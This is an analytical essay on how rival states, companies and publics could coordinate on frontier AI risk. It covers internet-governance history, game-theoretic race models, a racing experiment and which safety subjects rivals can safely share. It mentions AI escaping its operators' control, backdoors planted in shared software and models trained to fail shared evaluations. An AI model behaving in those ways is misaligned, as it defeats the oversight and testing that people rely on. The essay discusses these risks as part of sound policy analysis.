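# Coordinating on frontier technology risk among adversary states, rival groups and the public

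## Who has to coordinate, and what coordination means

Frontier technology risk is the danger of large-scale harm from technology at the limit of what people can build. People have little experience with such technology, and few parties control the most capable versions. Advanced AI is the main current example; nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens are older ones. These risks are hard to manage because the parties able to cause or prevent a disaster do not trust one another, and most of the people it would harm have no say in the decisions.

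Figures for AI show the mismatch. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by forty experts from forty countries, puts the United States' share of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters at 75% in 2025 and China's at 15%. The major discussions of AI governance exclude 118 countries, most of them in the global South.

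### What makes the risk international

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so the systems that qualify change as the technology advances. The Chinese-led World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines it by capability, without a fixed threshold of compute, the processing power (mostly specialized chips in data centers) that developers use to train and run AI. No government can manage the risks of these systems alone, for four reasons.

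The effects of AI models cross borders. Anyone with a network connection can use a model hosted abroad, or copy one whose files have been published. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025) argues that national rules alone therefore constrain little, and that no country can stay unaffected. This argument is sound for cyberattacks or a model that escapes its operators' control. It is weaker for harms within one country, such as those from a biased welfare algorithm, because that country's courts can deal with them.

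Private companies are the main builders of advanced AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from a Stanford University institute, lists 95 notable AI models from 2025, of which companies alone produced 87 and universities alone produced one. Governments made the first nuclear weapons, so they could bargain over what they owned. With AI, the decisions about safeguards and release are made by companies, which don't sign treaties.

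Civilian and military users want the same systems. A model that finds flaws in software helps whoever runs it, whether defender or attacker. Even safety work overlaps with military concerns. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that testing whether a model could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon involves sensitive national-security information. The World Internet Conference's 2026 report acknowledges the importance of military AI but excludes it, so its proposals don't cover the area where distrust is greatest.

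Finally, the technology changes quickly. According to one study that the United Nations panel cites, the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. If that pace held through a two-year treaty negotiation, the systems at signing would handle tasks about 11 to 64 times as long as those at the opening session. Officials would also have trouble classifying AI harms, though they can usually recognize a reactor accident or a disease outbreak. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) gives the example of a cyberattack that goes on to compromise a laboratory's biosafety controls. It is not obvious which agency should respond to that, or from which country.

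### Governments alone, or governments with others

Under multilateral governance, only governments make the rules, usually through treaties or international organizations. The political scientist Robert Keohane reserved "multilateral" for groups of three or more states, so a deal between only the United States and China would be bilateral. Under multi-stakeholder governance, companies, experts, civil society or citizens take part alongside governments.

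The word "multi-stakeholder" had some earlier use in sustainable development, but it acquired its present meaning in arguments over who should run the internet. For *Multistakeholder Cooperation*, Kummer (2013) searched personal files from the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN conference held in two sessions. He found the term first in the Geneva Action Plan of 2003, in an obscure passage about web portals for indigenous peoples. At the time, negotiators mostly spoke of "private sector-leadership". A UN working group that met between the two sessions brought the newer term into general use. The United States wanted the private sector to lead, while China backed leadership by governments, and one member of the group, cited in CircleID's *Multistakeholderism and Its Discontents*, credited the term with bridging the two views.

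The second session of the World Summit on the Information Society adopted a definition of internet governance in November 2005. Paragraph 34 of its *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* defines it as governments, the private sector and civil society, "in their respective roles", developing and applying the shared principles, norms, rules, procedures and programs that shape how the internet evolves and how people use it. The definition doesn't include the term "multi-stakeholder", which comes a few paragraphs later in a call for such an approach "as far as possible, at all levels".

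The phrase about respective roles did not settle who should decide, so camps that disagreed on this could sign the same document. Elsewhere that document reserves policy authority over public issues to states, and asks for management that is "multilateral, transparent and democratic" with the full involvement of everyone else. Doria, in *Use [and Abuse] of Multistakeholderism in the Internet*, identifies two readings that have coexisted ever since, one in which all stakeholders take part on an equal footing and another in which governments consult the rest and then decide. UN members reaffirmed the Tunis definition in December 2025, as the Internet Society's *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF* reports. During the same review, according to Global Partners Digital (2025), members of the G77 group of developing countries objected that governments and companies in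 the global North increasingly shape decisions that affect them, while the European Union defended the multi-stakeholder principles.

In *Multistakeholderism*, Raymond and DeNardis (2015) define the concept as at least two classes of actor (states, intergovernmental organizations, firms or civil society) governing a public matter together, with authority spread among them under procedural rules. A safety pact among AI companies alone does not meet this definition, and neither does a treaty among states. They found that much of internet governance does not meet it either, despite its multistakeholder rhetoric.

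The Global Challenges Foundation's *Multistakeholderism Filling the Global Governance Gap* (2019) distinguishes two forms of multi-stakeholder governance. In the "ancillary" form, an intergovernmental body brings outsiders into its own process, while in the "executive" form, a body with mixed membership does the governing. The World Internet Conference's 2025 proposal for AI, a UN-centered system with defined roles for companies and researchers, is much closer to the ancillary form. A government or company that endorses "multi-stakeholder" AI governance could mean either form, so it is important to find out who would make the final decision.

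### Coordination, collaboration and cooperation

Speakers often use "coordination", "collaboration" and "cooperation" interchangeably, and researchers in international relations and in management science define them differently. Bucknall and colleagues offer usable definitions. Coordination means that parties acknowledge shared views or pursue common goals separately and in parallel. Their example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, in which ministers from 27 countries and the EU affirmed a shared intent to guide AI toward good uses without undertaking joint work. Collaboration means that parties carry out an activity together, as the American and British AI safety institutes did in a joint testing exercise. Cooperation is the general word for both.

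The difference between coordination and collaboration matters most between adversaries. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans would keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Under these definitions that is coordination, because each government applies the agreement to its own arsenal and shows the other nothing. As a result, neither can see whether the other has complied. Collaboration lets each side see more of what the other is doing, but it also gives a hostile partner chances to learn secrets, improve its own systems or plant a hidden flaw in shared software. Policy documents seldom use the terms this way. The World Internet Conference, for instance, includes joint testing and shared incident records in "coordinated governance", although both are collaboration under these definitions.

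### The parties and their leverage

Adversary states come first because only they can restrain their own armed forces, and because they hold legal power over most frontier developers. The United Nations panel counted 59 notable models from American institutions in 2025, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from the rest of the world. (Stanford HAI, using a February 2026 database snapshot, counted 50 for the United States and 30 for China; such lists are compiled by hand.) Washington and Beijing can each issue warnings, limit development and admit inspectors, and each can withhold chips, data and expertise. Either can also defeat a limit on frontier AI by staying out of it, since the other would then be restraining itself while its main rival went ahead.

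A few states without frontier developers have companies that the supply of AI chips depends on. The Dutch company ASML dominates the market for the most advanced chip-printing machines, and TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost every leading AI chip, so the governments with jurisdiction over those two firms could slow everyone's progress. Most other countries have no such power, and most cannot inspect the systems their citizens use. They can still supply sites, energy and data, report harms that developers miss, and refuse to adopt a product or a rule. If they stay outside an agreement, a developer that dislikes the limits at home may move to one of them.

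Some states gain influence by joining a bloc, a group of states that usually negotiates or votes together. The European Union's influence comes from its market. Companies that sell high-risk AI systems there will have to report serious incidents, wherever their headquarters are. The G77 relies on its numbers. ITU's *WSIS+20 Review* records that UN members adopted the outcome of the December 2025 internet review by consensus, a procedure that lets a large group of objectors hold up a text, though it gives them no power to hold up the training of an AI model. A bloc of this kind can deny a deal between great powers the status of a global rule, and governments that want others to follow the deal value that status.

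Companies hold the knowledge and most of the hardware. Government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share, according to the United Nations panel, and Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without the training code. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Companies can therefore decide whether to give outsiders access for testing, report incidents or delay a release. Mengesha adds that staying vague about their plans preserves their bargaining power with regulators and competitors, which gives them a reason to resist precise commitments. However, once a company has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), it can no longer monitor misuse or withdraw the model.

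Scientists can block very little, but they contribute evidence, testing methods and a habit of working across hostile borders. American and Chinese researchers co-author more papers than researchers from any other pair of countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain as the Americans' largest foreign partner in 2017, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Scientists can also withhold their labor or their endorsement. It is unsettled whether they count as a separate party. The Tunis Agenda placed the academic and technical communities inside the other stakeholder groups, which Doria disputes, and many of the people who know frontier AI best work for the companies that build it.

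Within each country, opposing political camps decide how long an international commitment lasts. In the United States, a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so one party can usually block it. If a president makes an agreement without the Senate, a later president can drop it. A camp out of power can therefore offer a foreign government assurance that a deal will survive the next election.

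Citizens vote, pay taxes, buy products and give early notice of harm. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week. The World Internet Conference proposes that the public report risks and take part in oversight, which is a much smaller role than sharing in decisions. Many governments reply that they already speak for their people. Doria argues that a government represents a person only as the citizen of one place, while the same person is also a worker, a parent and a user of technology with interests that cross borders. This is a fair argument for hearing from more people, though it does not show that self-appointed advocates are the right ones. The vote is the public's strongest means of blocking anything, but in some of the countries that matter most, people cannot vote or their votes have no real effect.

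### What any arrangement has to do

These parties first need a motive to coordinate. Mengesha observes that safety benefits everyone, while the burden falls on whoever slows down. This encourages free-riding, in which a party benefits from others' restraint without restraining itself. The parties also need a subject that rivals can work on without giving each other secrets or better weapons.

The parties then need ways to talk to each other. Talks between governments (Track 1) can commit them, while talks between experts without that authority (Track 2) can explore what officials are not ready to say. An incident channel is an agreed line by which one government warns another of a dangerous technological event. It is one kind of confidence-building measure, a modest step that lowers the risk of misreading a rival. Advance notice of a test is another. Mengesha finds that nuclear safety, public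 health and infrastructure protection all use a prior commitment to notify, compatible procedures and a standing forum. Those fields developed these arrangements over decades, but there may not be that much time for AI.

Coordination also requires verification, the gathering of evidence on compliance, because contact alone does not show whether anyone is keeping a promise. The World Internet Conference proposes reviewing companies' records, testing how their models behave and exploring technical checks on hardware. Its five priorities (evaluation, verification, incident response, rules for agents and open models, and help for countries with less capacity) make a reasonable program for parties that already want to act together. Participation is a separate task, which involves getting parties to that point and keeping them there when they would gain by leaving.

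Representation concerns who speaks for the people and countries absent from the negotiations, and whether they can change the outcome. The last task is getting consent at home. Negotiators can deliver only deals within their government's win-set, the set of international deals it could get accepted domestically. Elections give only a rough and late indication of which deals those are. Some governments have also tried mini-publics, which are groups of citizens chosen by lottery to reflect a population. Members learn about a question, deliberate and make recommendations, which are usually not binding.

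## When rivals gain from mutual restraint

Rivals gain from mutual restraint when each would rather both hold back than both race. They may still race, because each side also weighs what it would gain by racing alone and what it would lose if only the other raced. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, makes this comparison explicit by giving each outcome a value.

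### One rivalry, three possible games

Suppose two states each decide whether to race toward a powerful AI system or hold back. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 0.2 and a catastrophe is worth 0. Mutual restraint is worth C to each state. If both race, catastrophe follows with probability p; otherwise each has an even chance of winning, so the average payoff is 0.6. If only one races, catastrophe follows with probability q; otherwise the racing state wins. The three sets of numbers below are illustrations, not estimates.

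| Outcome for one state | Payoff | Prisoner's dilemma (C=0.7, p=0.2, q=0.1) | Stag hunt (C=0.7, p=0.4, q=0.35) | Deadlock (C=0.5, p=0.1, q=0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | C | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| It races alone | 1−q | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Its rival races alone | 0.2(1−q) | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Both race | 0.6(1−p) | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.54 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Its payoff is 0.90 rather than 0.70 if the rival holds back, and 0.48 rather than 0.18 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 0.48, although both would have got 0.70 by holding back. A promise to hold back cannot solve this, because each side would gain by breaking it.

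The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, while any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Here a lone racer gets 0.65, less than the 0.70 it would get by keeping a pact, so neither side wants to cheat on a partner that is holding back. But if the rival races, racing is better than holding back (0.36 against 0.13). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and the outcome depends on whether each side trusts the other to hold back. With these numbers, a state should hold back only if it is at least 82% sure that its rival will too. If p were 0.6 and q were 0.5, 41% would be enough.

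In a deadlock, both states prefer the race (0.54) to mutual restraint (0.50). Neither would gain from an agreement to restrain themselves, so diplomats can help only by changing what the outcomes are worth to them.

The risk when one side races alone, q, determines whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. With C at 0.7, cheating is no longer the better choice once q reaches 0.3, however dangerous a two-sided race may be. Evidence that a two-sided race is dangerous is therefore not enough for restraint. Each government must also believe that it risks disaster even if it races alone. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that governments should believe this. They reason that if superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly everything) would bring decisive military power, a race to build it risks war between great powers as well as loss of control. They conclude that the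 race is a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found a similar switch between games. They model two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could replace human thinking on most economic and military tasks. The first to build it gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If either country rushes, both lose c. A country that goes slowly against a rushing rival has a chance x, below one half, of finishing first. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when c is less than (0.5−x)(A−B), and a stag hunt (the RAND researchers call it a coordination game) when c is greater. For example, if A is 1, B is 0.2 and x is 0.2, the switch comes when c is 0.24.

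The basic model has no deadlock, because both countries are always better off if both go slow than if both go fast. Their chances of winning are the same either way, and going slow avoids the danger. A government that badly wants AI's economic benefits soon might still prefer that both go fast.

### What the leader will accept

The table is for evenly matched states, but one may be well ahead. Let w be the leader's chance of winning an open race. The leader does at least as well by joining an agreement if C ≥ (1−p)(w + (1−w)×0.2). With C at 0.7 and p at 0.2, a leader with an 80% chance of winning expects 0.672 from the race and joins. A leader with a 90% chance expects 0.736 and refuses. The break-even chance is about 84%.

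The laggard would gain enough from an agreement to offer the leader a concession for joining. When the leader has a 90% chance of winning, the laggard expects only 0.224 from the race, so an agreement worth 0.7 would gain it 0.476. The leader needs a concession worth 0.036, perhaps a larger share of the benefits or a rule that protects part of its lead. The leader would also join without a concession if it came to believe that the risk of catastrophe was 24% instead of 20%.

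Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, did a similar calculation for an agreement that security devices on AI chips would help to police. They set the value of cooperation at 1, of winning at 1.5, and of both defeat and catastrophe at 0. With a 10% risk of catastrophe, a state gains by cheating only if cheating gives it more than a 74% chance of winning. By the same formula, a leader with an 80% chance of winning would narrowly prefer to stay out of the agreement (1.08 against 1), but would join if the risk of catastrophe were above 17%. Aarne and Petrie concede that states would probably rather lose to other humans than be destroyed by AI. Scoring both outcomes at 0 therefore makes racing look worse than it is compared with the agreement.

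### Older theories of cooperation between enemies

Nuclear strategists worked on this problem long before AI. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin described arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies. Both sides want to avoid a war that neither intends, limit the damage if one comes and spend less on preparing for it. In their view, arms control did not require disarmament and could even mean adding certain weapons if they made a surprise attack less tempting.

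Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained why states that want only safety may still arm against each other. Steps one state takes to protect itself can make its neighbors less secure, so they respond, and all may end up worse off. Jervis argued that the problem eases when defense is easier than attack, and when states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Cooperation is also more likely when being cheated does little harm and there is little to gain from cheating. In the table, this would mean raising the 0.2 that a safe loser receives or lowering the winner's 1.

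Defensive AI is hard to distinguish from offensive AI because the same systems serve both purposes. A rival that sees a new data center cannot tell whether it poses a threat, and may assume that it does.

Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile in the prisoner's dilemma. Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments in which programs played the game against one another many times. The winner, tit for tat, began by cooperating and then copied its opponent's last move. Axelrod and Robert Keohane applied the idea to international politics in 1985. They argued that cooperation depends on how far the parties' interests overlap, how much they value the future and how many of them there are, and that institutions can help by making behavior easier to see. If the dilemma's payoffs came up every year and one act of cheating led to permanent racing, restraint would be the better choice for any state that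 valued next year's payoff at 48% or more of this year's. The chance that a catastrophe would end the game strengthens the case for restraint.

This remedy works less well if the race can end. Abraham and colleagues built a repeated version of their model in which AGI may arrive in any round and end the game. Cooperation can last if another round is likely enough and if, in the meantime, both countries do better when both develop slowly than when both develop fast. The threat of future punishment therefore weakens as the two sides come to think that AGI is close, which is also when they are most tempted to race.

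In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a longer contest between two profit-seeking firms and suggest that the results may also apply to the United States and China. Each firm chooses its speed at every moment. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research advances. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, keeping pace with the threshold is an equilibrium (a set of strategies that neither firm would gain by changing alone), but always racing at full speed is not. In between, both are equilibria, much as in a stag hunt. In one example from this middle range, a leader whose rival keeps racing would earn only 1.5% less by slowing down than by racing at once, but that loss is enough to keep it racing. Greater patience and faster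 safety research both favor restraint.

James Fearon pointed out in 1998 that a long future makes an agreement easier to enforce but can make it harder to reach. A state that cheats has more to lose, but the parties will also live with the terms for longer, so each has more reason to hold out for a better deal. At w = 0.9, the leader and laggard above would jointly gain 0.44 from an agreement, and many ways of dividing that gain would leave both better off than racing. They could spend years arguing over the division while still racing.

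### A model of racing or pausing toward superintelligence

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, asked when a state's self-interest would favor a moratorium on superintelligence. In their model, two states choose once between racing and pausing. A winner that raced loses control of its system 15% of the time, a figure they base loosely on expert surveys, while a winner that paused never does. Four variables determine the result:

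- the gap in capability between the frontrunner and the laggard;
- the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes all);
- the cost of losing control, measured against a safe win worth 1;
- technological uncertainty, which determines how reliably a lead turns into victory.

When two equal states compete for a winner-takes-all prize under low uncertainty (0.1 on the model's scale), racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to about 82%. By Roussel and colleagues' formulas, a mutual pause becomes stable once the harm from losing control is about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Above about 8.9 times, a state should pause even if its rival races. Between these thresholds the states are in a stag hunt, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of Trust. Below 1.6 they race. If the winner's advantage falls to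 0.7, the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty instead lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither side can be confident that racing would bring victory.

The threshold of 1.6 is fairly easy to meet. A government that thought uncontrolled AI could destroy its country would surely put the loss at more than 1.6 times the prize. A loss of nine times the prize is less certain, so the model supports a pause that both sides keep much more strongly than a pause by one side alone.

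In this model, the laggard resists a pause. If the leader would win 80% of the time when both sides are equally careful, it accepts a mutual pause at almost any level of harm from catastrophe, while the laggard accepts one only if that harm exceeds 3.1. This reverses the joining condition above, where the leader held out. There, both states receive the same C, so the leader gives up its advantage, whereas two pausing states in this model keep their original chances of winning, which protects the leader. Which side resists an actual moratorium would depend on whether the terms froze the existing gap or closed it.

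A "pause" of this kind still ends with a winner, so it is closer to careful development than to a lasting ban. Like the RAND model, this one is built so that deadlock cannot occur. Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that real governments would choose repeatedly, that more than two states might compete, and that domestic politics can pull leaders away from the national interest. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Their affiliation does not affect the algebra, but it is a reason to look closely at the model's assumptions.

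### What people did in an experimental race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports how people behaved in a race of this sort. Of 471 participants recruited online, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company developing a technology against one competitor. In every round, both chose between Safe development, which moved a company one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half.

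Unsafe development also earned players more in each round. Two safe players earned 1 each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one player was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the safe player earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100, and tied players split it. Each unsafe choice raised that player's risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A winning or tied player who suffered a setback lost everything earned in the race.

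Over the expected nine rounds, two players who were always safe would get 59 each (9 from the rounds and 50 from the split prize). Two who were always unsafe would each get 68 times 1−p, where p is their risk of a setback at the end, so restraint is better for both once p passes about 13%. Pairs in the 10% group had slightly more to gain by racing together (61 against 59), while the other groups had much more to gain from restraint (59 against 27 or 7). Cheating was still tempting in those groups because, with a maximum risk of 60%, a player who was unsafe in just one of the nine rounds against a safe opponent would have won the whole prize at a risk of about 7%.

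Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitudes to risk would predict their choices. The results supported neither prediction. The other findings are weaker evidence because they come from exploratory analysis that the researchers chose after seeing those results. The clearest is that people copied their opponents. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just made one.

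The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. In the fullest analysis, after both players chose Safe in a round, each step by which a player trailed raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result is barely statistically significant by the usual test, and is not significant when the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices. But among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those ahead were somewhat more likely to choose it again.

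The loser of the race in the experiment also faced no setback, however recklessly the winner had behaved, whereas an AI catastrophe could harm both sides. The experiment is therefore better evidence about competitive pressure than about shared risk, and its online volunteers had far less at stake than governments would. Still, the copying fits the stag hunt, in which people's choices depend on what they expect the other side to do.

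### Rivals may disagree about the risk, or lie about it

Governments act on their estimates of p, q and C, and experts disagree widely about the risk. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Two governments could honestly reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

One skeptical state is enough to start a race. Suppose one state accepts the stag-hunt estimates, with q at 0.35, while the other puts q at only 0.1. The skeptic would race even if the worried state held back, because it expects a payoff of 0.90 from racing and 0.70 from holding back too. If the worried state knows this, it will also race, because it values racing alongside the skeptic at 0.36 and holding back alone at 0.13. Even two worried states may race if each thinks the other is a skeptic.

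Each side also has reasons to mislead the other. A laggard can exaggerate the danger to try to slow the leader down, and a leader can play it down to obtain a larger concession for cooperating. Since both know this, a rival's warning has little credibility unless the rival also makes a sacrifice, such as delaying a valuable system of its own. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation needs common knowledge of the risks and a way to verify what the other side is doing.

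Researchers also disagree about whether a faster race would clear up these misunderstandings. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI, when states may misjudge one another, and that a faster and more open race could shorten it. Miles Brundage replies that speed is the problem, because competitors cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument depends on openness, which fierce competition tends to discourage, so Brundage has the stronger case unless rivals first agree to share information. Karl Mueller adds that a state may attack because it fears a rival is about to gain a decisive weapon, even if no such weapon is possible.

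Roussel and colleagues believe that perceptions are moving in favor of restraint. They point to the open letters of 2023, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year and the safety institutes that followed. These examples show that concern has spread, but much of the evidence is American or British, and some has not lasted. President Trump revoked another of their examples, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, in January 2025. Public statements are also weak evidence of what leaders in Washington and Beijing privately expect.

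### The case that racing is rational

Many critics of restraint think governments care most about their power relative to rivals. The American Enterprise Institute, as Roussel and colleagues quote it, warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China." In all three cases in the table, a unilateral pause is indeed the worst outcome short of catastrophe. Concern for relative power is a deeper objection because it also applies to mutual restraint. If a state valued only the difference between its own payoff and its rival's, mutual restraint, mutual racing and shared ruin would all be worth zero to it. Racing alone would be worth more than zero, so the state would race at almost any level of risk.

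Few governments care only about relative power, but even a mild concern for it can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each state subtracts a fraction of its rival's payoff from its own. With the numbers in the table, a fraction of 9% is enough to make cheating attractive again. With q at 0.5, the fraction would have to exceed a third. So the more governments care about relative power, the more dangerous racing alone has to look before they will hold back.

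Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a concern for survival will not stop a race already under way. A catastrophe would hurt a state whether it raced or waited, so its size drops out of the decision. In the table, racing against a racing rival is worth 0.6(1−p) and holding back is worth 0.2(1−q), where p and q are the chances of catastrophe under each choice. If a state's own choice makes no difference to the risk, p equals q, and racing is worth three times as much however high the risk is. Tan calls the conditions under which players deploy AI despite an expected loss the "suicide region." On this view, a smaller disaster would not serve as a warning, because the winner would still take everything. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, likewise found that once the market is large enough, firms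 race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

Tan and the RAND researchers, Abraham and colleagues, disagree less than it appears. The RAND researchers consider states that have yet to choose, while Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given, and in a stag hunt that is when racing is the best reply. Tan's conclusion would fail if a second racer added a great deal of risk. With q at 0.1, holding back alone would be the better choice once p passed 0.7. Tan's conclusion would also be weaker if the rival were willing to slow down in response, as firms can in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

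Tan also assumes that second place is worth almost nothing. Fearon disputes this in the RAND and Pennsylvania collection, arguing that AGI is unlikely to let a state safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival or block its missiles. A state that loses the race but keeps its nuclear deterrent still has much of what it values, and the more a state expects to have after losing, the less reason it has to race.

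Tan's remedies include sharing the prize. If winner and loser each received 0.6, a side that raced alone would get at most 0.6, less than the 0.7 from mutual restraint. A side that joined a race would get no larger share than if it stayed out. But the winner might by then be powerful enough to refuse to hand over the loser's share.

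## Which subjects adversaries can safely work on together

Two governments that both want less risk can still be harmed by working together on the wrong subject, because a joint project may give a rival a better weapon or reveal weaknesses in a country's defenses. The usual safeguards mostly examine the partner. Universities ask about a foreign colleague's military links and check sanctions lists, and governments screen foreign investors. Bucknall and colleagues argue that few of these checks consider the technology, and they suggest judging each subject by four kinds of harm.

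### Four ways joint work can do harm

Safety research can make AI more capable in general. For example, developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, which makes the models both better behaved and more useful. A government that fears powerful AI may decide against such research, and one that wants the added capability may prefer to keep it to itself.

Joint work can also help one side more than the other. This worries the leader most, because the other side has more to learn from it. A laggard could apply the results to its own systems, or learn from the people, data and computers that the project gives it access to.

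Joint research on AI risks may expose secrets that have nothing to do with AI. To estimate what hackers could do to a power grid with an AI system, researchers need to know how the grid works and how its operators protect it, which few governments would tell an adversary.

Finally, a hostile partner may use the project to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret means of access) in shared software or by using computers lent for safety research to build something harmful.

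### Why verification research and shared protocols rate easier

Bucknall and colleagues apply these tests to four areas. Verification research is work on ways to confirm claims about AI systems, such as how much compute a developer used to train one. Protocols are written procedures and best practices. Infrastructure means shared computers and software for safety research. Evaluations measure what a model can do and how safely it behaves. The table summarizes their reasoning.

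| Area | Advances AI generally | Helps the rival relatively | Exposes secrets | Allows sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Unlikely in most cases | Unlikely if checks cover only agreed facts | Possible, about chips and data-center security | Possible, through a flaw that hides cheating |
| Protocols | Unlikely | Minimal | Unlikely, unless the rules are very detailed | No direct opening, but states may skew standards |
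| Infrastructure | Possible, since the tools have many uses | Possible, but partners could notice | Possible, if it builds on national systems | Serious, through misuse or backdoors |
| Evaluations | Indirect, if developers chase scores | Serious for tests of dangerous abilities | Serious for subjects such as hacking | Low for shared test questions, higher for joint testing |

Verification research is one of the safer subjects because verification usually confirms something the owner has already disclosed. The parties can also agree in advance how much a check may reveal. Under the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory, the planes carry only certified sensors of a set resolution. Evaluations are harder to limit this way because they are meant to find out what a model can do.

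Verification research still carries risks of exposure and sabotage. Inspectors in a data center could learn about its security, and a partner could build in a flaw and use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that designers work in the open and pay outsiders to find flaws. They add that some proposed devices would not depend on the details of the chips they monitor. A government will also more readily trust a jointly designed device, because its own engineers helped to build it.

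Protocols carry the least risk because they mostly record what both sides already know. Two governments could agree on what counts as an AI incident, or on what a company's safety plan should contain, without accessing each other's models. The danger is political, because states and companies use standard-setting to favor their own products. Bucknall and colleagues point to telecommunications standards that Chinese firms promoted internationally and that China then applied to foreign companies, though they regard such abuse as the exception.

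These ratings cover only risks, so a protocol may be rated safe to share because it changes very little. They also describe broad areas, and projects within each area vary a great deal. A joint evaluation of whether chatbots invent facts is less sensitive than joint work on security hardware for data centers, even though evaluations are rated riskier overall. Governments would do better to apply the tests to each project.

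Scientists have already drawn up a common list of subjects. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including the United States and China. It divides the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and keeping control of systems after release. It also identifies areas of mutual interest, where competitors gain by sharing, as rival aircraft makers do with safety information. The document is not binding on governments, and officials would still have to decide which subjects to clear for joint work.

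### Biological misuse, worked through the tests

The United States and China both have reason to want a shared method for judging whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon, since an engineered disease could reach either country. One common method is an uplift study, which compares how well people perform a task with and without the model.

Such a study would not improve a model directly, but its score would give developers a target, and a weapons program could use that score to measure its own progress.

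The risk of helping the rival is greater. Evaluators try to draw out the most a model can do, because a weak attempt would understate the danger, but their techniques can also improve ordinary performance. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step". This greatly improved results on many tasks, and some developers have since built it into their models' standing instructions. An American team that shared its best techniques might improve Chinese models, and a Chinese team might likewise improve American ones.

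The test questions are sensitive too, because they show which steps their writers consider hardest and perhaps which threats the writers' country is least ready for. The correct answers would be dangerous no matter who had them.

If the two sides tested a model together, each would need close access to the model and the testing system, and could tamper with either. A government could also contribute test questions it had already trained its own models to fail.

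The whole project is therefore too risky to do together, but the two governments could safely agree on how to choose participants, what to compare them with, how large a difference counts as serious and what to tell each other afterward. Each would write its own questions, keep its best techniques to itself and test its own models at home. They could rehearse the method together on a harmless task.

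Under this approach, rivals would agree on a protocol for evaluating models, but neither side could confirm the other's results. A low score might mean that the model is safe, that the test was poor or that the side reporting it lied. Early trials suggest that evaluators can test a model without revealing the questions, which might eventually let each side check some of the other's results.

### Permissive action links

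In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links with the Soviet Union, its main enemy, to help it guard its nuclear weapons. The United States kept this useful idea separate from the secrets around it. A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from detonating a weapon without authorization, usually by requiring a code, so it protects against a thief or a rogue officer.

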